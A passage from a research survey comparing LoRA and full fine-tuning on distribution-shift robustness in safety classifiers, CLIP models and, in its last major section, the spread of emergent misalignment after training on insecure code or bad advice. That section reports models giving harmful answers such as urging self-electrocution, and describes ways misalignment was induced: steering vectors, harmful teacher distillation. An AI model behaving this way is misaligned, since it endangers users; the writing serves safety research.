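Both methods did best at a quarter of their original learning rate, but the reduction raised LoRA's score by over 3 points and full fine-tuning's by almost nothing. Part of the reason may be the square-root scaling that Alderete and colleagues used for LoRA. It makes each training step change the model more, so a learning rate that works with the usual scaling can be too high.

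They then repeated the main test at the better rates, again with 15 seeds per method. LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, close enough to count as equivalent even with a margin of 1 point. The better rate also reduced LoRA's standard deviation between seeds from 2.0 points to 0.7.

The learning rate can also distort comparisons among versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten of them on commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. When the rate was tuned for each version, all ten peaked at about 37%. One version, LoRA-GA, consistently needed a rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's, so at any shared rate at least one of the two would have been poorly tuned.

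### What the model learns to write

When Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to follow its label with a sentence giving a reason, LoRA's in-distribution accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.7% and full fine-tuning's rose from 81.3% to 82.6%, closing the gap between them. Both improved even though the label comes first, so the reason can't influence it when the model is in use.

The extra length of the answers doesn't explain this gain. When every label came with the same fixed sentence, LoRA scored 78.2%, slightly below its score with labels alone. It scored 80.3% with reasons written for other prompts, and 81.1% when those prompts had the same label. So about 60% of the gain remained when the reason fitted the label but was written for a different prompt.

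Part of the gain from adding reasons may come from a poor learning rate, as with the encoder. Halving the rate raised LoRA's score with labels alone to 80.4%, which would reduce the gain from 4.0 points to 2.3. Alderete and colleagues did not retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate, so the gain when both versions are well tuned is unknown.

### Scores on unfamiliar prompts

Alderete and colleagues tested the same models on three OOD sources. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of them disguised to get past safety filters. ToxicChat contains real messages from chatbot users. The prompts they took from OR-Bench are harmless but look harmful. The last column shows how many of these the models wrongly flagged as unsafe, so lower is better. The other columns show balanced accuracy. All figures are for the original learning rates.

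| Model and output | Method | Aegis 2.0 (ID) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new output layer | LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, new output layer | Full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, new output layer | LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, new output layer | Full | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |
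| Decoder, written label | LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| Decoder, written label | Full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, label and reason | LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% |
| Decoder, label and reason | Full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% |

Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA in all nine OOD comparisons without reasons. Some of these differences are much larger than chance would explain. For example, the encoder's 5.8-point gap on WildJailbreak has a standard error of about 1.1 points, calculated from the spread between seeds. The decoder's gaps on ToxicChat, of 1.7 and 1.0 points, are small enough to be noise. With reasons, the two methods were about level.

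Alderete and colleagues also calculated AUROC, which measures how well the encoder ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones, regardless of the threshold for flagging them. On WildJailbreak it was about 77% for full fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA, so the encoder's result isn't just due to how readily it flags prompts.

Whether LoRA was less robust than full fine-tuning depends on the measure. From Aegis to WildJailbreak, the encoder dropped 18.8 points with LoRA and 15.0 with full fine-tuning, which also had the higher OOD score. The decoder with a new output layer had a lower OOD score with LoRA, but it also dropped slightly less (23.5 points, against 24.3 with full fine-tuning) because it started from a lower ID score. Eight combinations of model and method are too few to fit a trend and calculate effective robustness.

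The biggest uncertainty is the learning rate. LoRA's original rate was clearly too high on the encoder, which weakened its ID score and could also have weakened its OOD scores. Alderete and colleagues report no OOD scores at the better rates and kept no trained weights, so finding out would mean training the models again.

Converting every prompt to capital letters, a simple synthetic shift, widened full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder from 2.1 points to 6.3. But on the decoder with a new output layer, LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 ahead. A method can therefore look more or less robust to the same shift depending on the pretrained model.

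Other choices made a larger difference than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Adding reasons raised the decoder's WildJailbreak score by 13.3 points with LoRA and 11.0 with full fine-tuning. Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model given only an instruction and no training on the task, scored 76.8% on Aegis, below all the trained models, but 77.7% on WildJailbreak, above all of them. It wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the OR-Bench prompts. This resembles the robustness of zero-shot models in the question-answering survey, but Ministral is about twenty times larger than the trained models, and its pretraining data may have included some of the test prompts.

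### Other results from 2026

Few other recent language-model studies report OOD scores for both PEFT and full fine-tuning. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares LoRA-based methods with each other, so it doesn't show how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. Its own method, which represents uncertainty about the LoRA update, was trained on one question set and tested on six shifted ones. It had the highest accuracy on five of the six, and its largest lead over the next-best method was 1.5 points, on health questions. How a developer trains a LoRA update can therefore affect OOD accuracy a little.

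*Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) does include both. It reports how far scores on four general benchmarks, which include commonsense and science questions, fell after models were trained on a specialised domain. This measures retained general ability more than robustness to distribution shift. Rank-16 LoRA lowered the average benchmark score by between 0.68 and 3.96 points, depending on the model, and the results varied little across three seeds.

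Full fine-tuning was much less predictable. On Qwen3 it lost 0.46 points on average, less than LoRA lost on any model. On OLMo, three runs with different seeds lost 1.50, 8.22 and 8.86 points, so a single run could have made full fine-tuning look either fairly harmless or far worse than LoRA.

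## Evidence from image and image-text models

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, both trained on captioned pictures from the web. It can classify a photo without any task training by choosing the best match among captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, report that a large version of CLIP scores 76.6% on the photo collection ImageNet and averages 73.4% on five shifted versions of it. Researchers can therefore measure how much of this robustness remains after adaptation.

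### CLIP adapted to ImageNet

In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted a smaller CLIP model using 100 training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept the image encoder and added an output layer whose initial weights were the text encoder's vectors for the class names. They trained this layer together with either the whole encoder or one of eight PEFT methods.

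The four shifted test sets contain newly collected photos (ImageNet-V2), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-S), and photos that an older network misclassified (ImageNet-A). The table gives accuracy.

| Method | What it trains in the encoder | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| BitFit | Only the constants added after multiplications | 75.3% | 55.4% |
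| LayerNorm | Only the normalisation parameters | 74.8% | 55.9% |
| Houlsby adapters | Two adapters per layer | 75.0% | 56.9% |
| AdaptFormer | Adapters alongside the feed-forward blocks | 75.6% | 56.1% |
| RepAdapter | Adapters without a nonlinearity | 76.5% | 56.2% |
| Convpass | Adapters that also combine neighbouring image patches | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| LoRA | Low-rank updates to query and value matrices | 76.6% | 55.9% |
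| FacT | Low-rank updates with parts shared across layers | 74.7% | 56.1% |

Every PEFT method beat full fine-tuning on the shifted sets by at least 12 points. Weaker learning of the task can't explain this, since Houlsby adapters and full fine-tuning both scored 75.0% on ImageNet. The PEFT methods differed by only 2.2 points on the shifted sets, although they change quite different parts of the network. The comparison didn't include soft prompts.

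The size of the gap may depend on the learning rate. Mai and colleagues report a single rate of 0.00003 for this experiment. Wortsman and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same size of CLIP on ImageNet at that rate and at one-tenth of it. The two runs differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, where the higher rate did worse. A developer who chose the rate by ImageNet accuracy would have had little warning of this. A lower rate might have closed much of the gap that Mai and colleagues found, though the two studies used different amounts of training data and slightly different test sets.

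### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT, or WiSE for short. After full fine-tuning, they average each weight with its value before fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for the pretrained weights, $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones and $c$ for a number between 0 and 1, the new weights are

$$\theta_c=(1-c)\,\theta_0+c\,\theta_1=\theta_0+c\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

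For example, if training moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.46, then $c=0.5$ sets it to 0.43. The second form of the equation shows that averaging keeps the direction of the change but shrinks its size. The result is a single model that runs at the usual speed.

Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained one, and all the models on the path between them also perform well. Why this happens is only partly understood. Averaging two networks normally produces one that performs badly, and if the two started from different random weights, the average does no better than guessing.

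The next table shows accuracy for the large CLIP model, with $c=0.5$ for the averaged version. ObjectNet contains photos of objects in varied scenes.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Only the output layer trained | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
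| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, then averaging | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, and lowered it on the other four. Freezing the encoder and training only the output layer preserved more robustness, but average accuracy was still slightly below the zero-shot score. The averaged model did best on every test set, including ImageNet.

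Mai and colleagues then applied averaging to their own models. For LoRA this means multiplying the update by $c$, and for adapters they scaled down the adapter's correction. Averaging helped the PEFT models, but it helped full fine-tuning more, and the averaged fully fine-tuned model overtook them on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

This result weakens the case for freezing weights to protect robustness. Full fine-tuning had evidently not erased CLIP's general abilities, since moving the weights partway back toward their pretrained values recovered them. Developers who need to save storage still have a reason to prefer PEFT, because weight averaging produces a full-size model for each task.

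### Step size and the optimizer

Two studies from 2026 also suggest that comparisons with CLIP depend heavily on how far training moves the weights. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same four learning rates, with five seeds each. After adapting CLIP to recognise pet breeds, Xia tested it zero-shot on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object, on which unadapted CLIP scores 60.2%.

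At their best learning rates, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the pets (91.9% and 91.2%), but LoRA kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100 while full fine-tuning kept only 5.0%. At the lowest rate, LoRA kept nearly all of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, but only because it had hardly learned anything, reaching 19.1% on the pets.

This experiment measures retained general ability more than robustness to shift, and the low score for full fine-tuning may exaggerate the damage. Zero-shot classification matches images to captions, so an image encoder that is no longer aligned with its text encoder could fail at this while still distinguishing the objects.

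Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, adapted CLIP with 1 to 16 images per class on 11 datasets. Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer often did worse than unadapted CLIP, but with plain stochastic gradient descent it beat LoRA and the other PEFT methods they tried.

With so few images, Adam's running estimate of gradient size is too low, so its steps are too big. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain gradient descent. When Mrabah and colleagues lowered Adam's learning rate on six datasets so that its first steps matched those of gradient descent, its average accuracy rose from 14.5% to 76.0%. These ID results don't show which method is more robust, but they do show that researchers can mistake a fault in the optimizer settings for a weakness of full fine-tuning.

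### Corrupted pictures and questions

*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 ways of adapting a model, including full fine-tuning, under synthetic shifts. In the models tested, CLIP's image encoder passes its output to a small language model (BART or T5), which writes an answer or a caption. The comparison uses three datasets of questions or statements about pictures and one captioning dataset.

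They produced 96 visual corruptions, mostly by applying effects such as blur, noise and snow at five levels of severity. The 87 textual corruptions include typing errors, dropped words and sentences translated into another language and back. Their main measure is the share of its clean score that a model keeps on corrupted data. (They call this relative robustness, a term that Taori and colleagues use for something else.)

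For BART, the next table compares full fine-tuning with one set of adapters shared by all the tasks. The last two columns show the average score on corrupted data, which is the clean score multiplied by the share kept.

| Dataset | Corrupted input | Share kept, full | Share kept, adapters | Score, full | Score, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Picture | 84.9% | 85.8% | 56.6 | 56.0 |
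| VQAv2 | Text | 73.7% | 77.6% | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| GQA | Picture | 89.2% | 82.5% | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| GQA | Text | 66.9% | 67.5% | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| NLVR² | Picture | 90.3% | 90.0% | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| NLVR² | Text | 87.1% | 88.5% | 63.6 | 65.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that adapters can be more robust than full fine-tuning with comparable clean performance. The table supports this for VQAv2 and NLVR² with corrupted text, where adapters did better on both measures. Elsewhere the differences are mostly small, and in three rows each method did better on one of the two measures. The large loss on GQA pictures seems to come partly from sharing one add-on between tasks, since a shared LoRA update kept 82.6% there and separate updates for each task kept 91.2%.

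Soft prompts scored 44% to 47% on clean VQAv2 questions, about 20 points below the other methods, so Chen and colleagues left soft prompts out of their robustness figures.

With both full fine-tuning and PEFT, training on more data raised clean scores but tended to lower the share of those scores that models kept under distribution shift. Tuning more parameters didn't reliably improve robustness either, and on GQA larger adapters sometimes reduced it.

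The models kept more than half of their clean score on all three question datasets when every picture was replaced with a blank one. Some of this is lucky guessing, but it also suggests that models with every kind of add-on had learned the shortcut of answering from the wording of the question.

### Changes of style and adversarial attacks

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked 231 image models as they were fine-tuned with full fine-tuning, output-layer training alone, and five PEFT methods. To test natural shifts, they used DomainNet, which contains images of the same kinds of object in six styles, including photos, clip art and quick drawings. They trained each model on one style and tested it on the others.

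OOD accuracy closely tracked ID accuracy. Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, at 73% on average, and training only the output layer had the lowest, at 61%. The PEFT methods differed little from full fine-tuning.

This looks like the opposite of what Mai and colleagues found, but the two studies started from different models. Li and colleagues used one pretrained to sort images into fixed categories. It couldn't classify DomainNet pictures until it had a trained output layer, so it had no zero-shot robustness to lose. They also compared each model's peak OOD score during training, which hides any later damage from full fine-tuning.

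The adversarial results were quite different. Li and colleagues searched for pixel changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range that would make a model fail. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%. This trade-off appeared with every tuning method.

Methods were compared by the area under the curve of each one's best combinations of ordinary and adversarial accuracy. The method with the best trade-off varied by dataset. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning scored 0.26, ahead of LoRA at 0.23 and adapters at 0.21. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set with ten classes, LoRA scored 0.14 and adapters 0.12, ahead of full fine-tuning at 0.11.

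### Visual prompts

In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) tried a method close to prompt tuning for images. They trained a 30-pixel-wide border of pixel values and added it to every image before a frozen model processed it. For 224 by 224 pixel colour images, this border has 69,840 trainable numbers.

The experiments used three datasets from WILDS, a collection of natural distribution shifts. Camelyon17 tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from training. The second dataset tests models on satellite images from new regions and years, and the third on wildlife photos from new cameras. The table gives out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

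| Pretrained model | Camelyon17, visual prompt | Camelyon17, full | WILDS average, visual prompt | WILDS average, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.8% | 83.3% | 58.1% | 61.6% |
| Instagram ResNeXt | 87.1% | 86.5% | 51.1% | 65.3% |
| BiT-M | 83.3% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 88.0% | 49.7% | 65.6% |

With CLIP, the visual prompt scored 6.5 points higher than full fine-tuning on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples, but 3.5 points lower on average. Its advantage on Camelyon17 did not extend to the other two datasets.

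Even the Camelyon17 lead is uncertain, because tumour detectors that do equally well on the original hospitals can differ greatly on a new one. Bahng and colleagues give only one figure per method, with no measure of spread between runs. They also report no ID scores for WILDS, so we cannot calculate performance drops or effective robustness.

### What applies to language models

The findings about training settings probably carry over best to language models, because large learning rates and miscalibrated optimizers are not specific to images. Alderete and colleagues found that the learning rate explained LoRA's in-distribution disadvantage in their text classifier. A language study that compares PEFT with full fine-tuning at only one learning rate is therefore open to the same doubts as the CLIP studies.

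Weight averaging could work for language models that can already attempt a task zero-shot, as most current chat models can. It makes less sense for a BERT model with a new output layer, because that layer starts with random weights. Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification, so language models may not see the same gains of several points.

The 12-to-14-point advantage of PEFT over full fine-tuning shouldn't be assumed to hold for language models either. The survey of question-answering models found no noticeable advantage for PEFT, even though the zero-shot language models it tested were unusually robust.

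The corruption benchmark is closest to the language case because the part that Chen and colleagues adapted was itself a language model. Its results for misspelled and reworded questions are evidence about small models of that period, but the edits were synthetic, so the results are little evidence about a change of topic or source.

The pixel attacks have no direct equivalent in text, because an attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 but not a word. Still, the finding that adversarial robustness can fall while OOD accuracy holds steady is a good reason to test the two separately in language models too.

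## Tuning method and the spread of misaligned behaviour

If training teaches a model harmful behaviour, it is better for that behaviour not to generalise beyond the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. The model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

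In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define the spread of misaligned behaviour as an increase in such behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the training domain and that doesn't merely reflect a loss of ability. Measuring it therefore requires inputs from outside that domain. The model trains on code and then answers open-ended questions about other subjects.

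Vulnerable code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues framed the same code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

The spread of misalignment also depends on the kind of shift. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained LoRA models on harmful answers from 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to new topics within the same task than to new tasks within the same topic. Training on bad medical advice, for example, tends to cause more misalignment in financial advice than in medical summaries.

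### Insecure code and Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether the tuning method affects this spread. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 6,000 insecure answers to programming requests. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruct version had also been trained to follow instructions. They tuned one group of models with rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers and the other with full fine-tuning. They also trained control models on secure answers to the same requests.

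Each trained model then gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, none of which mentioned code. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Each rate in the table combines 3,200 answers from four random seeds. The last column gives the difference in percentage points with its 95% interval.

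| Model | Method | After insecure code | After secure code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | LoRA | 3.41% | 0.09% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Base | LoRA | 1.84% | 0.44% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 0.19% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | 0.09% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

LoRA produced broad misalignment in both models, while full fine-tuning produced no clear increase in either. Training a small number of parameters can therefore spread an unwanted behaviour more widely than training all of them.

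With a fifth seed included, the rates for LoRA on the instruct model varied between runs, at 0.12%, 2.88%, 4.75%, 5.12% and 5.50%. Anyone who trained only the first of these models would have found no effect. The rate for full fine-tuning never exceeded 0.75% in its ten runs on insecure code.

LoRA used a learning rate of 0.00001, and full fine-tuning used 0.00002. This difference could matter, because the learning rate explained LoRA's lower ID accuracy in Alderete and colleagues' prompt-safety classifiers. Drake and Eberstadt therefore trained LoRA with the same program and learning rate as full fine-tuning. On the instruct model, LoRA still gave 3.50% misaligned answers, compared with 0.12% for full fine-tuning. The learning rate is unlikely to explain this gap, although the check used only one seed.

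### Rank and learning rate

Within LoRA, lower ranks spread the behaviour more at the original learning rate. The instruct model gave 10.4% misaligned answers at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt then repeated the lowest and highest ranks at two other learning rates:

| Rank | Learning rate | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Final training loss |
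|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 3.8% | 19.6% | 0.179 |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 0.155 |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 0.145 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.142 |

At the lowest rate, the rank-1 model wrote no code, so it had no new behaviour to spread. At the other two rates, rank 1 led to more misalignment than rank 64.

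The rank-64 models always reached a lower training loss, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rank from the effect of how well a model fits its training data. It therefore doesn't establish that tuning fewer parameters makes misalignment spread further. Each setting also had only one seed. Since five rank-32 runs ranged from 0.12% to 5.50%, the differences between neighbouring ranks could easily be chance.

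### Movement inside the model

Drake and Eberstadt also measured how training changed the model's activations, which are the vectors that pass between its layers. They averaged the activations for misaligned answers, did the same for aligned answers, and took the difference. This gives a direction $\hat P$, which they call the misalignment persona. If $\Delta$ is the change in average activations that fine-tuning causes on a fixed set of texts, and $\hat P$ has length 1, then

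$$\cos(\Delta,\hat P)=\frac{\Delta\cdot\hat P}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the change points directly toward the persona, 0 if it is perpendicular to the persona direction, and −1 if it points directly away. Rank-1 LoRA moved the instruct model's activations by 88 units in total and by 15.1 units along the persona direction, so the cosine is $15.1/88\approx0.17$. Full fine-tuning moved them by 154 units in total and by 16.1 units away from the persona, so the cosine is about −0.10.

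LoRA at rank 32 had a cosine of +0.11 on the instruct model and +0.15 on the base model. Full fine-tuning had cosines of −0.10 and −0.07 respectively, so the two methods seemed to move the model in opposite directions along this axis.

That finding depends partly on which texts are used. These cosines come from the answers that Drake and Eberstadt used to define the persona. On a separate set of 200 answers, LoRA's cosines on the instruct model were also slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.08, while full fine-tuning's was −0.21. Full fine-tuning had the lower cosine on both sets. The insecure code was not responsible for the movement away from the persona. Over four seeds, full fine-tuning of the instruct model had an average cosine of −0.073 after insecure code and −0.065 after secure code.

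There is good evidence that such directions causally affect behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had no harmful fine-tuning raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%.

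*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model acquired in earlier training. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning moved the instruct model back toward the base model, but by a similar amount for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and for secure and insecure code (cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80). Such erosion therefore can't explain why LoRA spread misalignment and full fine-tuning did not.

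Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing persona instead. At the start of training, pushing the model's activations toward the persona lowered its loss on insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the same push made almost no difference, which is consistent with the model no longer needing the persona for the task.

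They also tested whether full fine-tuning avoided the effect because it changed the weights too much. A penalty for moving the weights from their starting values left misalignment at 1.12% or less, even when it was strong enough to eliminate the insecure coding. Making the update smaller did not, by itself, make misalignment spread.

### Was the task learned equally well?

If the model had barely learned to write insecure code under full fine-tuning, there would be little misalignment to spread, and the evidence on this is mixed. The final training loss was 0.20 to 0.22 with full fine-tuning and 0.13 to 0.14 with LoRA. LoRA fitted the training data better despite having less capacity, which counts somewhat against the explanation based on capacity.

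Drake and Eberstadt matched the losses by lowering the learning rate for full fine-tuning to 0.000003. The instruct model then gave 6 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with 2 for its secure-code control. LoRA models with a similar loss gave 28 out of 800. A difference in training loss therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

The fully fine-tuned models also tended to answer general questions with code. At the original learning rate, 702 of the instruct model's 800 answers were code, and only 87 were coherent prose. This is also a failure to limit the effects of training to programming, but the misalignment score doesn't count it. Among the prose answers, 1 of 87 (1.1%) was misaligned at the original learning rate, 7 of 429 (1.6%) at a rate of 0.00001, and 6 of 196 (3.1%) at the loss-matched rate. A LoRA run scored 6.1% on the same measure. LoRA still did worse, but the gap was smaller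 among prose answers than in the headline rates, and the full fine-tuning percentages are based on very few misaligned answers.

Another doubt is that full fine-tuning may have taught the models less about writing insecure code than LoRA did. Over three seeds, 19.5% of the coherent code from the fully fine-tuned instruct models was insecure, compared with 13.7% after training on secure code, so full fine-tuning evidently taught some of the unwanted skill. In a similar test, LoRA models wrote insecure code 26% to 28% of the time.

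### Other datasets and models

Full fine-tuning did not protect against openly harmful training data. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same models on bad medical advice and used good medical advice as a control. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for one seed.

| Training data | LoRA, base | LoRA, instruct | Full, base | Full, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.00% | 4.75% | 0.00% | 0.12% |
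| Bad medical advice | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.38% | 0.25% | 0.88% | 1.00% |

Training on bad medical advice led to broad misalignment with both methods. Full fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of 13.9% with risky financial advice and 6.4% with dangerous advice about extreme sports. Developers therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning to keep a harmful behaviour from spreading.

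The contrast on insecure code may also be specific to certain models. A single-seed test on the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B also found a higher rate of misaligned answers with LoRA (16 of 400) than with full fine-tuning (1 of 160). But on the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, LoRA models gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. With Google's Gemma-2-27B, the rate was 1.7% after insecure code and 0.5% after secure code, a difference that could be due to chance. Drake and Eberstadt did not compare the two methods outside the Qwen2.5 family.

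In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, showed emergent misalignment with both random seeds. Three others showed it with one seed. Larger models were more susceptible overall.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size when they trained eight open models on 13 datasets, again with rank-32 LoRA. They measured eight harmful behaviours and expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the score is

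$$\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the layers in the Qwen model pass information between tokens through a mechanism other than standard attention, and LoRA left this mechanism unchanged. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this could explain the low score. If so, where a LoRA update acts may matter as much as its rank.

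### More training, more misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. In the seven runs with a significant effect, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping at that checkpoint would have avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. With GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

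Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that LoRA models mostly became more misaligned as their training loss fell. The researchers tried several learning-rate schedules, but none gave a meaningfully better-aligned model at an equal or lower loss.

This seems to conflict with the rank-64 results above, where a lower loss went with less misalignment. The training data may explain some of the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues tested the schedules on risky financial advice, where the harm is explicit in the training answers, whereas insecure code may leave more room for a solution that applies only to code. The rank-1 results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding, since the misaligned share of prose answers rose as the loss fell.

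The training objective can matter as well. Askin and colleagues used a misaligned teacher model to train student models on harmless prompts. In one version, the student generated its own answers and the teacher only scored how likely each token was. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it trained on answers generated by the teacher. Filtering harmful text out of a dataset would not prevent this.

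### How far to trust the rates

Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on which questions are asked and how the answers are scored. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues measured a rate of 20% for GPT-4o on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored identical answers with different judges and thresholds and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are odd but harmless, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

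A rate of 3.4% on its own would therefore be weak evidence. The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is stronger because both used the same data, questions and judge, and the secure-code controls stayed below 0.5%. One of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and disagreed with the judge on 20 of the 80 it had flagged. If a quarter of LoRA's flagged answers were false alarms, its rate would fall from 3.4% to about 2.6%, still well above the 0.3% for full fine-tuning.

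A model can have a low rate on the usual eight questions and still have changed. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions but scored 0.18 for increased discrimination. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B could have caused similar changes that the eight questions missed.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical about the phenomenon as a whole. They reproduced it by training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA. Training on as few as 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and the sudden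 changes in LoRA's weights that earlier work had reported. Features of the data such as answer length could affect the size of the effect in Qwen2.5-32B, but they can't fully explain the difference between two tuning methods used on the same examples.

### Soft prompts and adapters

No published experiment appears to have induced emergent misalignment with a soft prompt or a bottleneck adapter, so it is unknown whether the behaviour would spread with these methods as it did with LoRA.

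Related results suggest that soft prompts could cause broad misalignment, at least with some data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmful medical and security examples in an ordinary text prompt led to broad misalignment in 2% to 17% of answers, without changing any weights. The study found no effect from insecure code. They also cite work in which adding a single vector to a model's activations caused broad misalignment.

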